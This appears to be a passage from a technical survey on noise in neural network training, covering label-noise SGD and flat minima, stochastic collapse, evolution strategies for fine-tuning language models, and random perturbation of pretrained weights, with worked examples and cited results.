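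Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, worked out the general rule for label noise near solutions that fit every training example. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, extended it to whole training runs. In their version, the program adds ε to each label, where ε is +σ or −σ with equal probability. If the loss on example i is ½(fᵢ − yᵢ)², its gradient becomes

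(fᵢ − yᵢ − ε)∇fᵢ.

Where the model fits perfectly, each example's gradient reduces to −ε∇fᵢ. For a batch of B examples, the covariance of this term is σ²G/B, where G is the Fisher matrix, which equals the Hessian H at such a point. The covariance of label noise is therefore exactly proportional to the curvature, which is only approximately true of minibatch noise.

Now take a direction with curvature h. At each step, the gradient shrinks any displacement from the valley floor by a factor of 1 − ηh, while the noise adds variance η²σ²h/B. The two balance when the variance of the displacement is

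λ/(2 − ηh), with λ = ησ²/B.

For a small learning rate this is about λ/2, whatever the curvature. Steep directions receive more noise but also pull back harder. The curvature term from the first section then says that the jitter raises the average loss by ½ trace(H) × λ/2, which is

(λ/4) trace(H).

The original loss is zero everywhere along the valley floor, so it does not oppose this small extra term. The term's effects accumulate and gradually move training toward solutions with a smaller Hessian trace. At a perfect fit, this trace equals the average squared sensitivity of the model's outputs to its parameters, which is the form Blanc and colleagues use.

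The two-parameter model from the previous section, with output ab and a single training example whose correct answer is 1, shows how slow the slide is. Wherever ab = 1, the trace is a² + b². With e = ab − 1 − ε, one step of gradient descent multiplies the gap a² − b² by exactly

1 − η²e².

Suppose training starts near a = 10, b = 0.1, where the trace is about 100, with η = 0.001 and σ = 1. Fitting the example takes a few dozen steps. Halving the gap takes roughly 670,000 steps, and the run approaches a = b = 1, where the trace is 2, only after several such halvings. With clean labels, e goes to zero and the gap stops shrinking almost at once. Blanc and colleagues saw the same two phases in a small network trained with label noise to draw a curve through points. The network first fitted the points, then much more slowly simplified the curve, which ended with a length of about 4.3. In a separate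 run without label noise, the final curve's length was about 5.2.

At larger learning rates the approximation λ/2 breaks down. Damian and colleagues show that the penalty on a direction with curvature h is then

−(λ/2η) log(1 − ηh/2),

which is close to λh/4 for gentle directions but grows without limit as h approaches 2/η. At η = 0.1, a direction with curvature 19 attracts about 58 times the penalty of a direction with curvature 1. Large learning rates therefore act most strongly on the very sharpest directions.

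Blanc and colleagues' proof follows a run only until it has moved about η^0.4, a distance that Damian and colleagues consider too small to affect the model's predictions. Damian and colleagues' proof links many such stretches together and shows that a run starting close to a perfect fit comes near a stationary point of the loss plus the penalty, though that point need not be the flattest solution.

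### Experiments with label noise

Damian and colleagues tested whether label noise can improve image classifiers that label every CIFAR-10 training image correctly but do poorly on new images. They started with two such networks. One was trained with full-batch gradient descent and had 76% test accuracy. The other had memorised random labels before it was trained on the true ones, and had 48%. Ordinary SGD would not move a network away from an exact perfect fit. When the researchers trained with 20% of labels randomly flipped at each step, the first network reached the accuracy of a network trained normally with SGD, and the second came within 1% of it. Test accuracy rose as the trace of the Hessian fell.

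That correlation, over three seeds, doesn't prove that flatness caused the improvement. The evidence for a causal link is stronger in problems where theory identifies the flat solutions. Blanc and colleagues tried to reconstruct a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 (one with only five independent rows) from 2,500 measurements. Training fitted the measurements with or without label noise, but the reconstruction stayed badly wrong without it. Adding label noise brought the error on new measurements to zero, because the flattest solutions in this problem have a small nuclear norm, which favours low rank. *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization* (2023) found the same difference in models that multiply several matrices together.

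Real data can contain label noise that nobody added. Blanc and colleagues note that their procedure is equivalent to ordinary SGD on a data set containing every example twice, once with the label too high and once with it too low. No model can fit both copies, so the noise never stops. Text is presumably similar, since the same words can have many continuations.

But this result depends on noise that matches the Hessian. Damian and colleagues show that other kinds of noise may push in a direction that is not the slope of any fixed penalty, and they construct a case in which minibatch SGD cycles forever. The effect also depends on the optimiser. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) proves that with label noise, Adam minimises a different measure of sharpness from the one SGD minimises. Adam's measure more strongly favours sparse solutions, which have many parameters at or near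 zero.

In the "lazy" regime, a network's weights stay so close to their starting values that it learns hardly any new features. *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that label noise moves two-layer linear networks out of this regime into a "rich" one, where the features do change. The paper reports supporting experiments on synthetic and real data, but its theory covers only this type of network.

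### Symmetries and noise equilibria

In the model with output ab, multiplying a and dividing b by the same number doesn't change any prediction. *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies symmetries of this kind, which are common in neural networks. Gradient descent without noise keeps a² − b² constant in the limit of tiny steps, so the final balance between a and b depends on where training started. Noise in a raises a² − b² on average, and noise in b lowers it. Each parameter's noise is multiplied by the other parameter, so the smaller parameter receives more noise and grows.

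The movement stops where the two effects cancel, at a point that Ziyin and colleagues call a noise equilibrium. They prove that, for a broad class of symmetries, each line of equivalent solutions has exactly one such point, although it may lie at infinity. It lies at infinity, for example, in networks with normalisation layers. Because the loss does not depend on the overall size of the weights, every gradient is at right angles to the weight vector. By Pythagoras's theorem, every noisy step therefore makes the vector longer, and only weight decay stops the growth.

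A noise equilibrium need not be flat. Suppose a hidden unit has an incoming weight w and feeds two outputs through weights u and v, and the correct outputs are 1 and 0. A perfect fit then has u = 1/w and v = 0, and the trace of the Hessian is 1/w² + 2w². The noise balances when

w²(s₁ + s₂) = s₁/w²,

where s₁ and s₂ are the variances of the label noise on the two outputs. If they are equal, the equilibrium has a trace of 2.83, the lowest possible. If the second output is 99 times as noisy, w² falls to 0.1 and the trace rises to 10.2. The noise on the second output reaches v through w, so training shrinks w, and u has to grow to keep the first output correct.

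*Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) finds the same thing in an exactly solvable model of deep linear networks, where sufficiently uneven label noise can make the solution arbitrarily sharp. This result limits the claim that label noise favours flatness to cases where the noise is about equally strong on every output. The paper also hypothesises that very uneven noise across tokens may explain why transformers, the networks behind most language models, become sharper during training.

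Ziyin and colleagues checked their predictions on a small nonlinear network with 40 inputs, trained to reproduce its input with extra noise on one output. The internal representations learned by SGD matched the theory, while those learned by full-batch gradient descent didn't. They note that gradient descent with finite steps can in principle reach the same equilibria, because each step overshoots slightly, but in practice they found this much harder without noise.

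### Collapse to simpler subnetworks

If all of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are zero, and its activation function maps zero to zero, every minibatch gives those weights a zero gradient. Two neurons with identical weights receive identical gradients and stay identical. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, call such sets of weights invariant sets, because SGD can't leave them. A network in such a set behaves like a smaller one. Since the noise that could move a neuron off the set also vanishes there, training runs that come near the set can drift toward it.

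The coin-toss example shows how strong the attraction can be. Suppose the gradient pushes a small weight away from zero by 2% per step, while a coin toss adds or subtracts another 50% of its value. The weight is multiplied by 1.52 or 0.52, so on average it grows by 2%. But one toss of each kind leaves it at 79% of its value, a typical shrinkage of about 11% per step. In continuous time, with growth rate μ and noise of strength ζ times the weight, the logarithm of the weight changes at the average rate

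μ − ζ²/2,

and the weight collapses to zero if ζ² exceeds 2μ.

The noise can therefore push training toward higher loss. Chen and colleagues use the loss ¼(θ² − μ)², which has two minima at ±√μ and a peak between them at zero. With weak noise, runs gather around the minima. Once the noise strength ζ is large enough that ζ² exceeds 2μ, they all end up at the peak.

Whether this helps on new data depends on what the network loses. Chen and colleagues analyse a linear student network that learns from a noisy teacher. The student fails to learn any component of the teacher's signal weaker than a threshold set by the learning rate and the noise. The weak components are mostly errors in the data, so ignoring them improves the student's predictions. The threshold would presumably also remove a real pattern that was weak enough.

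To look for collapse in practice, researchers trained two standard image classifiers, VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. After training, many neurons in the same layer had nearly identical incoming and outgoing weights, and higher learning rates generally left fewer independent neurons. Loss and accuracy had levelled off by 10,000 steps, but training longer at the high rate still reduced the number of independent neurons and led to better test accuracy once the researchers lowered the rate.

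The batch-size results fit the theory less well. In the theory, the noise depends on the ratio of learning rate to batch size, so smaller batches should also cause more collapse. In the experiments, however, batch size affected the number of independent neurons in complicated ways. The learning rate may be acting partly through something other than noise.

### Is noise what makes networks generalise?

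Networks with enough parameters to memorise their training data often still do well on new data. Many researchers have credited this to the noise in SGD. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) tested that explanation in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* by removing the noise. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with all 50,000 images in every batch and reached 95.68% accuracy, comparable to a strong SGD baseline.

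That run still used random data augmentation, which crops and flips the images differently each time, so Geiping and colleagues also trained on fixed images.

| Training images | Full batch | SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Original CIFAR-10, no augmentation | 89.17% | 84.32% (standard settings), 90.07% (tuned) |
| Fixed data set ten times as large | 95.11% | 95.20% |

To get this far with full-batch training, Geiping and colleagues took more steps, capped the size of the gradients and added a penalty on gradient size, based on the term that Smith and colleagues derived for reshuffled SGD. Without such measures, full-batch training found sharp solutions that did poorly, much like the 76% network that Damian and colleagues used as a starting point. Minibatch noise is therefore unnecessary on this task, but its bias toward small gradients still seems useful, and a designer can add that bias to the loss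 directly.

The result is an existence proof on one small data set. Full-batch training was also far less efficient, and it would take too much compute for a large language model because each step would need a pass over the entire training text.

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues went further and removed gradient descent altogether. They trained small networks by guess-and-check, which draws all the parameters at random, without using earlier guesses, until a network classifies every training example correctly. They report that these networks generalise too, as do networks trained with other methods that don't use gradients. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019) had already found that, on a larger network, eleven gradient methods and two non-gradient methods all generalised far better than a linear model.

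The proposed explanation, called the volume hypothesis, is that parameter settings that generalise well take up most of the space of settings that fit the training data, so almost any search will find one. Chiang and colleagues found some that generalise badly by training on 11 examples with a loss that also rewarded errors on five test examples, but ordinary SGD doesn't find them.

Guess-and-check is practical only for tiny problems. If a random network has an even chance of getting each two-class example right, fitting 16 examples takes about 65,000 guesses, and fitting 40 takes about a trillion. So the experiment can't directly test what happens with realistic amounts of data.

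*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that, in matrix factorisation, guess-and-check generalises worse as the model gets wider. It describes this as the first standard case in which the method is provably inferior to gradient descent. As the model gets deeper, guess-and-check generalises better. The volume hypothesis therefore holds for some shapes of model and fails for others. Where it fails, the paper credits gradient descent, which can favour some solutions over others without noise.

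Blanc and colleagues note that earlier work had recovered low-rank matrices by gradient descent without label noise, provided that training began with very small parameters and stopped early. With label noise, they reached the same solution from large starting values and without stopping early.

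## Evolution strategies and perturbations weighted by score

Guess-and-check learns nothing from its failed attempts. Evolution strategies (ES) also do without gradients, but they use the scores of their failures. In Ingo Rechenberg's original version of 1965, one parent competed with one offspring and the better one survived. Modern versions score a whole population and combine all of it into a single step:

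1. Draw N perturbations ε₁, …, ε_N. Each is a vector of d independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and variance one, where d is the number of parameters.
2. Score each offspring θ + σεᵢ to get a reward Rᵢ. The constant σ sets the size of the perturbations.
3. Convert the rewards to z-scores, Zᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ_R)/σ_R, where μ_R and σ_R are the mean and standard deviation of the population's rewards.
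4. Move the parent to θ + (α/N) Σᵢ Zᵢεᵢ, where α is the step size.

The same seed would produce the same perturbations whatever the objective. Only the weights Zᵢ direct the update toward higher scores, by moving the parent toward offspring that score above average and away from those that score below average.

### The gradient of a smoothed objective

On average, this procedure follows a gradient that it never computes. Let

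R_σ(θ) = E[R(θ + σε)]

be the average reward of the offspring of θ. This is a smoothed version of R, in which the value at each point is an average over its neighbourhood. The offspring have a bell-shaped density centred on θ. Shifting the centre makes offspring on one side more common and those on the other side rarer, and the relative change in density at θ + σε is ε/σ per unit of shift. Differentiating the average therefore gives

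∇R_σ(θ) = (1/σ) E[R(θ + σε) ε].

The score-weighted average of the perturbations ε, divided by σ, is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the smoothed reward R_σ. The reward R needn't have a gradient, which helps when it is a count of correct answers. Subtracting a constant from every score doesn't change the estimate on average, because ε averages zero. When z-scores replace the raw scores, the average step is approximately (ασ/σ_R)∇R_σ, where α is the learning rate and σ_R is the standard deviation of the scores.

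*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) interprets the estimate as measuring the slope in randomly chosen directions. Adding parameters does not necessarily make ES work worse, even though it adds directions to measure. For example, giving a linear model a second copy of every input doubles the number of parameters without making the problem harder. ES behaves exactly as before once the noise and the learning rate are reduced to match.

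Smoothing changes which parameters score highest. For small σ, R_σ is approximately R − (σ²/2) trace(H), where H is the Hessian of the loss −R, so smoothing penalises curvature. For example, suppose a reward with one parameter has two widely separated bell-shaped peaks, a sharp one with height 1 and width 0.1 and a broad one with height 0.8 and width 1. At σ = 0.01, the smoothed heights are 0.995 for the sharp peak and 0.80 for the broad one. At σ = 0.1, the sharp peak drops to 0.71 while the broad one stays near 0.80, so ES therefore favours the broad peak, where parameters still work after a random disturbance.

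In 2018, Lehman and colleagues observed this preference in a network with about 167,000 parameters. ES produced models that tolerated perturbation better than those from a finite-difference method, which estimates the slope of the unsmoothed reward.

For language models, *ESSAM* (Sun, Dang and colleagues, 2026) claims the opposite, that plain ES tends to end up in sharp minima. Its variant first steps toward lower reward, scores a second population there, and applies the resulting update to the original parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the variant averaged 78.27% across models, against 75.97% for plain ES. This gain is only indirect evidence about sharpness, and the variant must score two populations per step. Both claims can still be true, because smoothing with a small σ gives little protection against minima that are sharp on a larger scale.

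### When natural selection follows the gradient

Natural selection also combines blind variation with a score, and under certain conditions its average step points along the gradient of fitness. The fitness function f must stay fixed, the genome must consist of a fixed number of continuous traits, mutations must be tiny and equally likely in every direction, and lineages must not exchange genes. In the simplest version, a parent produces one exact copy and one mutant, and one of them is selected as the next parent. The mutant's chance of being selected depends only on the difference in fitness and never falls as its advantage grows.

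For a tiny mutation m, the difference in fitness is m·∇f. Every uphill mutation has an equally likely mirror image that goes downhill, and the uphill one wins at least as often. Sideways movements cancel, because mutants that lean equally far to either side of the gradient are equally fit. If the mutant wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β m·∇f)) and mutations are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the average winning mutation is

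(βσ²/2)∇f.

The argument extends to large populations in which many mutations circulate at once, as long as genes eventually mix throughout the population. Each mutation then either spreads to everyone or dies out. If the mutations are tiny and fitness is fixed, they don't affect one another's chances of spreading, so the sum of the mutations that spread also follows the gradient on average. The argument fails if the population splits into species, or if an organism's fitness depends on what the other organisms are like.

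If mutations aren't symmetric, the average winning mutation is no longer parallel to the gradient. With mean m̄ and covariance C, it becomes approximately

m̄ + (β/2) C∇f.

An uneven covariance tilts the step toward directions in which mutations are large, but the step still increases fitness. Suppose the goal is to minimise L = ½(x² + 100y²), which forms a valley along the x-axis. At (1, 0.1), the steepest descent direction is (−1, −10), mostly down the valley wall. If mutations are ten times as large along x as along y, selection moves the average along (−1, −0.1) instead, mostly along the valley floor. Mutations with a non-zero mean are more harmful because they add the same movement whatever the fitness function. This movement shrinks in proportion to mutation size, while the effect of selection shrinks with its square, so even a slight bias can dominate when mutations are small.

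Calling this an equivalence between natural selection and SGD overstates the similarity, because the distribution of minibatch noise depends on the data. In the two-example valley, that noise lay entirely in the steep direction, while symmetric mutations spread equally in all directions. If the gradients of two parameters are proportional on every training example, SGD always moves the parameters together, but mutation moves them independently. Letting the environment vary at random could make the biological model more realistic and can create correlated noise in selection too, but that noise might not match the noise of a given training run.

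The step size can also differ. Under the smooth rule above, the average step is proportional to the gradient, as in SGD. If the fitter of the two always wins, the average step has the same length however steep the slope is. The result also requires infinitesimal mutations, whereas SGD is useful partly because it works with large steps. With larger mutations, curvature also affects which mutants win.

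The gradient's appearance is also unsurprising, because only the gradient distinguishes one direction from another when mutations are symmetric and tiny. Almost any rule that favours higher scores will therefore follow it on average. The result supports the claim that selection climbs the local slope, but not claims about which of several solutions selection will reach, since that depends on the shape of the noise.

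In the evolutionary mutate-and-accept procedure of Whitelam and colleagues, with finite β and symmetric mutations of any size, the long-run density of runs is exactly proportional to exp(−βL). At this density, runs move between any two settings at the same rate in both directions. Langevin dynamics at temperature 1/β has the same distribution, so the procedure has the same preference for wide basins and may be just as slow to settle.

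### Fine-tuning language models with 30 offspring

Earlier work applied ES to neural networks with at most a few million parameters, often with 10,000 or more offspring per step. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied it to language models with up to 8 billion parameters, perturbing every parameter and using only 30 offspring per step. To save memory, their program stores each perturbation's random seed and regenerates the numbers as needed. Each offspring generates its answers by always choosing the most likely next token, so differences in score come from the parameters, not from random sampling.

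The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The researchers compared ES with two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO. GRPO samples several answers to a question and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average.

| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO (better of two settings) | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
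| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0% | 20.1% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2% | 55.1% | 54.2% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4% | 11.2% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

ES used the same settings for every model, while the reinforcement learning methods were tuned separately for each one. Other experiments haven't found such a large lead. On GSM8K, Sun and colleagues found plain ES slightly behind both PPO (77.72%) and GRPO (78.34%). Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a newer 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on four tasks. After 300 steps, ES was ahead of GRPO on all four, by between 1.5 and 5.2 points. These results suggest that ES is competitive with reinforcement learning, which is surprising because it tries only 30 directions in a space with billions of dimensions.

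One explanation is that good directions are common. Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that a few strongly curved directions account for most of the improvement, so the problem has far fewer effective dimensions than parameters. *Neural Thickets* (2026), which studies random guessing around pretrained weights, takes this to mean that a random perturbation has a good chance of containing some improvement. On this view, ES might work by finding offspring that score higher than the parent and moving toward them.

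### When every offspring is worse than its parent

Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, found that ES keeps improving even when few or no offspring beat the parent. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on Countdown and on 4 × 4 Sudoku for 500 steps each, with N = 30, σ = 0.001 and α = 0.0005. Each offspring attempted the same 800 problems. At first, a substantial share of offspring scored higher than the parent. Partway through training, this share fell to about zero, but the parent's score kept rising.

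The same pattern appeared in a second language model, OLMo 2 7B, and in a 60,000-parameter image classifier trained from scratch on handwritten digits. It was clearest when every offspring attempted all the problems. With smaller batches, some offspring beat the parent by luck. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) had suggested that single steps could behave this way under idealised conditions.

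Two offspring in the valley show how the update works. The reward is −½(x² + 100y²), and the parent at (1, 0) scores −0.5. One offspring, at (0.9, 0.1), scores −0.905, and the other, at (1.1, 0.1), scores −1.105. Both score worse than the parent because they have moved up the steep wall. Their z-scores are +1 and −1, so the update subtracts the second perturbation from the first. The shared movement up the wall cancels, leaving only movement toward smaller x. With step size α = 0.05, the new parent is at (0.95, 0) and scores −0.451.

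A hill-climber that accepted only improvements would have rejected both offspring. The ES update depends only on how the offspring's scores compare with one another, not on the parent's score. The smoothed-gradient formula already implies this, since lowering every score by the same amount doesn't change the average step. The theory of ES never required offspring better than the parent, though Dailey and colleagues call their finding a paradigm shift. Their contribution is the evidence that large models actually train without such offspring, and an explanation of when this happens.

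In billions of dimensions, perturbations rarely share a direction as these two do. But they all have almost the same length, so curvature that is equal in all directions lowers their scores by almost the same amount. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the length of a perturbation at σ = 0.001 is about 84, and it typically varies by less than one part in 100,000.

Dailey and colleagues also tested whether offspring that score worse than the parent can still be used to find good directions. They took 300 random directions and scored the model at nine distances along each. Scores far from the parent correlated with scores nearby, even where every distant model was worse than the parent. The correlation weakened as the gap between the distances grew, but in most cases it stayed positive. At the start of training, moving away from the parent left the average score about the same and only increased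 the spread. By step 100, it clearly lowered the average. Because offspring often beat the parent early in training, the result is compatible with the idea that good directions are common.

### Signal and noise in the update

Dailey and colleagues explain the progress by splitting the update into a part along the gradient (the signal) and a part at right angles to it (the noise). Let g be the gradient of the reward and ĝ the unit vector in its direction. Each perturbation is then

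εᵢ = uᵢĝ + εᵢ⊥,

where uᵢ is a single Gaussian number and εᵢ⊥ covers the other d − 1 dimensions. If the reward is linear nearby, an offspring's score differs from the parent's by σ|g|uᵢ. Dividing by the standard deviation σ|g| gives Zᵢ = uᵢ, provided the population's mean and standard deviation are close to their expected values.

The update along the gradient is therefore α times the average of uᵢ². That average is 1, so the expected signal is α, however many offspring there are. The sideways part is (α/N) Σᵢ uᵢεᵢ⊥. Its terms point in unrelated directions and partly cancel, which leaves a typical length of

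α√((d − 1)/N).

With 7 billion parameters and 30 offspring, the square root of the number of parameters divided by the number of offspring is about 15,000. For every unit the model moves along the gradient, it moves about 15,000 units perpendicular to it.

*Hyper-ES* (2026) regards this as a reason to search a much smaller space. It argues that random directions in so many dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another, which makes direct ES "ineffective and unstable" for language models. The geometry is right, but sideways movement lowers the reward only if the reward curves downward in those directions. With curvature included, Dailey and colleagues find that the expected gain per step is approximately

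αρ|g| − (α²/2N) trace(H),

where ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely the scores follow the gradient. The subtracted term is the cost of moving sideways. An average offspring pays a similar cost, (σ²/2) trace(H), but the parent's is smaller by a factor of Nσ²/α², which is 120 at these settings. A step can therefore improve the parent even though a random perturbation of size σ makes it much worse.

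Adding offspring reduces the harm from noise in the update but doesn't increase the signal, so once that harm is small, a larger population adds little gain per step. To check this, the researchers drew 30 separate updates at each of several population sizes from checkpoints of the Sudoku run. The average gain rose with population size and levelled off at about 30 offspring, while the length of the update kept shrinking.

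In other experiments, too, population size mainly affected the noise. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* trained a 500-million-parameter model on GSM8K. With 8 or 16 offspring, the model's reward declined later in training, while with 32 or 64 it kept rising. In models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, 16 offspring did nearly as well as 64. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) reduces the computation needed for large populations with EGGROLL. This method perturbs each weight matrix by a low-rank matrix built from much smaller ones. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) measured the variance of such updates and found it within 0.9% of the prediction at every rank tested. In its quadratic test problem, all the instability came from this sampling variance, since the average direction was the same.

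The update also shows why picking only the best offspring is wasteful. In another Sudoku run, Dailey and colleagues took only the best of the 30 perturbations at each step and shrank it to the length of a normal ES update. The model improved, but less than with the weighted average. On a linear reward, the best of 30 has an average uᵢ of about 2.04. Shrinking it by √30 leaves a movement of about 0.37α along the gradient, so the weighted average makes 2.7 times as much progress for the same step length.

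### Why a smaller perturbation doesn't help

When offspring at σ = 0.001 are all worse than the parent, reducing σ can make some of them better without improving training. In the Sudoku runs, some offspring beat the parent at σ = 0.0001 and 0.00025, but training made much less progress. Because the update uses z-scores, a smaller σ doesn't shorten the step and only changes how much of it is useful.

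The reason is noise in the scores. Each model answers deterministically, but tiny changes to the parameters flip some answers between right and wrong, so the score is jagged at distances far below σ. Dailey and colleagues treat this as random noise with standard deviation s. The variance of the population's scores is then

σ_R² = σ²|g|² + (σ⁴/2) trace(H²) + s²,

and ρ = σ|g|/σ_R. At small σ, the score noise s hides the slope. At large σ, differences in curvature between directions hide it. The best compromise is

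σ* = (2s²/trace(H²))^(1/4).

In the valley at (1, 0), with score noise of 0.01, the signal is 10% of α at σ = 0.001, peaks at 64% at about σ = 0.012, and falls to 14% at σ = 0.1. Score noise therefore reduces progress toward the objective but does not favour any particular direction.

At the best σ, the average offspring scores below the parent by

(√r/2)√(1 − ρ²)

standard deviations, where r = trace(H)²/trace(H²) is the effective number of curved directions. The valley has two directions, one much steeper than the other, so r is about 1 and many offspring beat the parent. With 100 equally curved directions and a weak gradient, the average offspring is about five standard deviations worse, and a population of 30 will almost never contain a better one. Well-chosen perturbations can therefore produce uniformly worse offspring. But the formula depends on a quadratic model, and tuning σ during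 a run would require estimating curvature and score noise from a few noisy scores.

Subtracting the scores of paired offspring, one perturbed by +ε and the other by −ε, can remove some of the noise. On a quadratic reward, the curvature terms cancel exactly. But *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* found that, except at small scales, pairing didn't reliably cancel the evaluation noise when the models generated new answers and the reward was correctness, because the two members of a pair answered too differently.

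The form of the reward also affects how large the population must be. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that with right-or-wrong scoring, some perturbations don't change the score at all. If 95% of them have no effect, a population of 30 contains 1.5 useful perturbations on average, and about one population in five contains none. A reward that varies smoothly, such as the probability of the correct answer, doesn't impose this minimum size.

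### Sideways drift and forgetting

Unlike minibatch noise, which disappears when a model fits every example, this noise doesn't fade as the model improves, because z-scoring rescales even tiny score differences to the same spread. The parent therefore keeps taking sideways steps of the same length, which worsen the objective by the same amount, (α²/2N) trace(H). Meanwhile the gradient shrinks, and progress stops when the gain from following it only offsets the harm from the sideways steps.

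This may explain why Liang and colleagues found that, with fixed settings, reward often rises and then falls. In their model, reward improves quickly along a few steep directions, while noise slowly accumulates along many gentler ones until the harm outweighs the early gains. Cognizant's *Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), a summary of that work, adds that larger models have a lower effective curvature dimension, which makes them easier to optimise.

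In directions that don't affect the reward, nothing opposes the noise, so the parameters follow a random walk. Hoy and colleagues derive an expected squared distance of α²Td/N after T steps. They trained Qwen3-4B on four tasks in turn, with 100 steps on each, N = 30 and α = 0.00075. The table compares the trained model's distance from the original with the prediction for exactly 4 billion parameters.

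| ES steps | Predicted distance | Measured, ES | Measured, GRPO after the same tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86.6 | 87.28 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 122.5 | 122.76 | 1.15 |
| 300 | 150.0 | 149.99 | 1.65 |
| 400 | 173.2 | 173.00 | 1.84 |

Almost all the movement is therefore noise. ES changed nearly every parameter, while GRPO left about 88% of them almost unchanged. The two updates were nearly at right angles, yet accuracy didn't collapse anywhere on the straight line between the two final models. Both models had solved the task, and most of the distance between them didn't affect their performance on it.

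Dailey and colleagues conclude that language models can undergo dramatic random changes "without affecting performance". This is true of the task being trained, but the changes can damage other abilities that the designers presumably want to keep. Hoy and colleagues found that after training on the four tasks, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8% with ES and risen to 78.3% with GRPO. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. In a single run with a Llama model, accuracy on Countdown fell from 37.4% to 20.3% during ES training on the other three tasks, but rose slightly with GRPO.

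Moving a model in a random direction harmed its general abilities about as much as moving it the same distance in the ES direction. GRPO's direction was more harmful per unit of distance, but GRPO moved the model a much shorter distance. To reduce forgetting, ES would therefore have to reach the same score with less movement in directions that don't raise it.

Either more offspring or smaller steps would reduce the sideways distance. If the signal is α per step and always points the same way, total progress along the gradient after T steps is S = αT. The squared sideways distance is then S²d/(TN), where TN is the total number of offspring scored. Halving the sideways distance for the same progress therefore takes four times as many evaluations, whether they go into larger populations or into more, smaller steps.

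## Random guessing around pretrained weights

Evolution strategies use the scores of many perturbations to compute a step and repeat this hundreds of times. In *Neural Thickets*, Yulu Gan and Phillip Isola instead perturbed a pretrained language model thousands of times, scored every copy and kept the best ones, without taking any further steps. Guess-and-check from scratch is practical only for tiny problems, but they found that many random perturbations of a large pretrained model improve it on a given task.

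### Solution density

Gan and Isola call the share of perturbations that help the solution density. For a model with parameters θ and a test score s, it is

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m],

where ε is Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ in every coordinate, and m is the required improvement. If 100 of 1,000 perturbed models score at least 5 points above the original, the density at a margin of 5 points is about 10%.

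Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters were each perturbed 1,000 times with σ = 0.005 and tested on tasks including GSM8K, the Countdown number puzzle and Olympiad mathematics. The share of perturbed models that beat the original by at least a given margin rose with model size, at each of several margins. In a set of 500 perturbations per model, the share that matched or beat the original rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest on GSM8K, and from 8% to 60% on Countdown.

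These last figures use a margin of zero, which is a lenient test. A perturbation that changes which questions a model gets right, without changing its ability, will match or beat the original about half the time. A share of 60% could therefore show mainly that most perturbations are harmless.

Because σ was fixed, part of the rise in density may reflect larger models' greater tolerance for noise of a given size. At σ = 0.005, every perturbed copy of the smallest model did worse than the original on GSM8K. But with σ between 0.001 and 0.003, selecting perturbed copies and combining their answers by vote raised the same model's accuracy from 39.9% to 54.1%.

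### Perturbations that help one task and hurt another

If pretraining had stopped short of a better all-round solution, the same perturbations should help on every task. Gan and Isola tested this by ranking 500 perturbations on seven tasks in mathematics, programming, story ordering and chemistry. They then subtracted the average correlation between the tasks' rankings from 1, which gives 0 if the rankings are identical and 1 if they are unrelated. This measure rose with model size, and perturbations that did well on one task often did badly on others. But noise in the scores also weakens the correlations, so a value near 1 doesn't by itself show that perturbations really specialise in particular tasks.

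Pretraining on a mixture of tasks could produce specialists. Suppose a model has one parameter x and two tasks with losses

L₁ = ½(x − 1)² and L₂ = ½(x + 1)².

Training on both equally leads to x = 0, where each loss is 0.5. Moving x to 0.1 lowers L₁ to 0.405, but raises L₂ to 0.605 and the average to 0.505. Half of all small random perturbations improve the first task and the other half improve the second, but all of them raise the average loss. A minimum of the pretraining loss, even a flat one, can therefore be a point where every individual task's loss has a nonzero slope.

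### The signal experiment

Gan and Isola reproduced the effect in a small network that predicts the next value of a one-dimensional signal. They pretrained it in different ways, perturbed its weights 1,000 times and had each copy continue a straight line.

Without pretraining, small perturbations hardly changed the network's predictions, and larger ones changed them but produced no curve that continued the line well. After pretraining on a mixture of lines, sine waves, square waves and other shapes, the perturbed copies produced many different continuations that resembled the training signals, and the best five followed the line closely. After pretraining on lines alone, the original network was already nearly perfect, so perturbing it brought no improvement.

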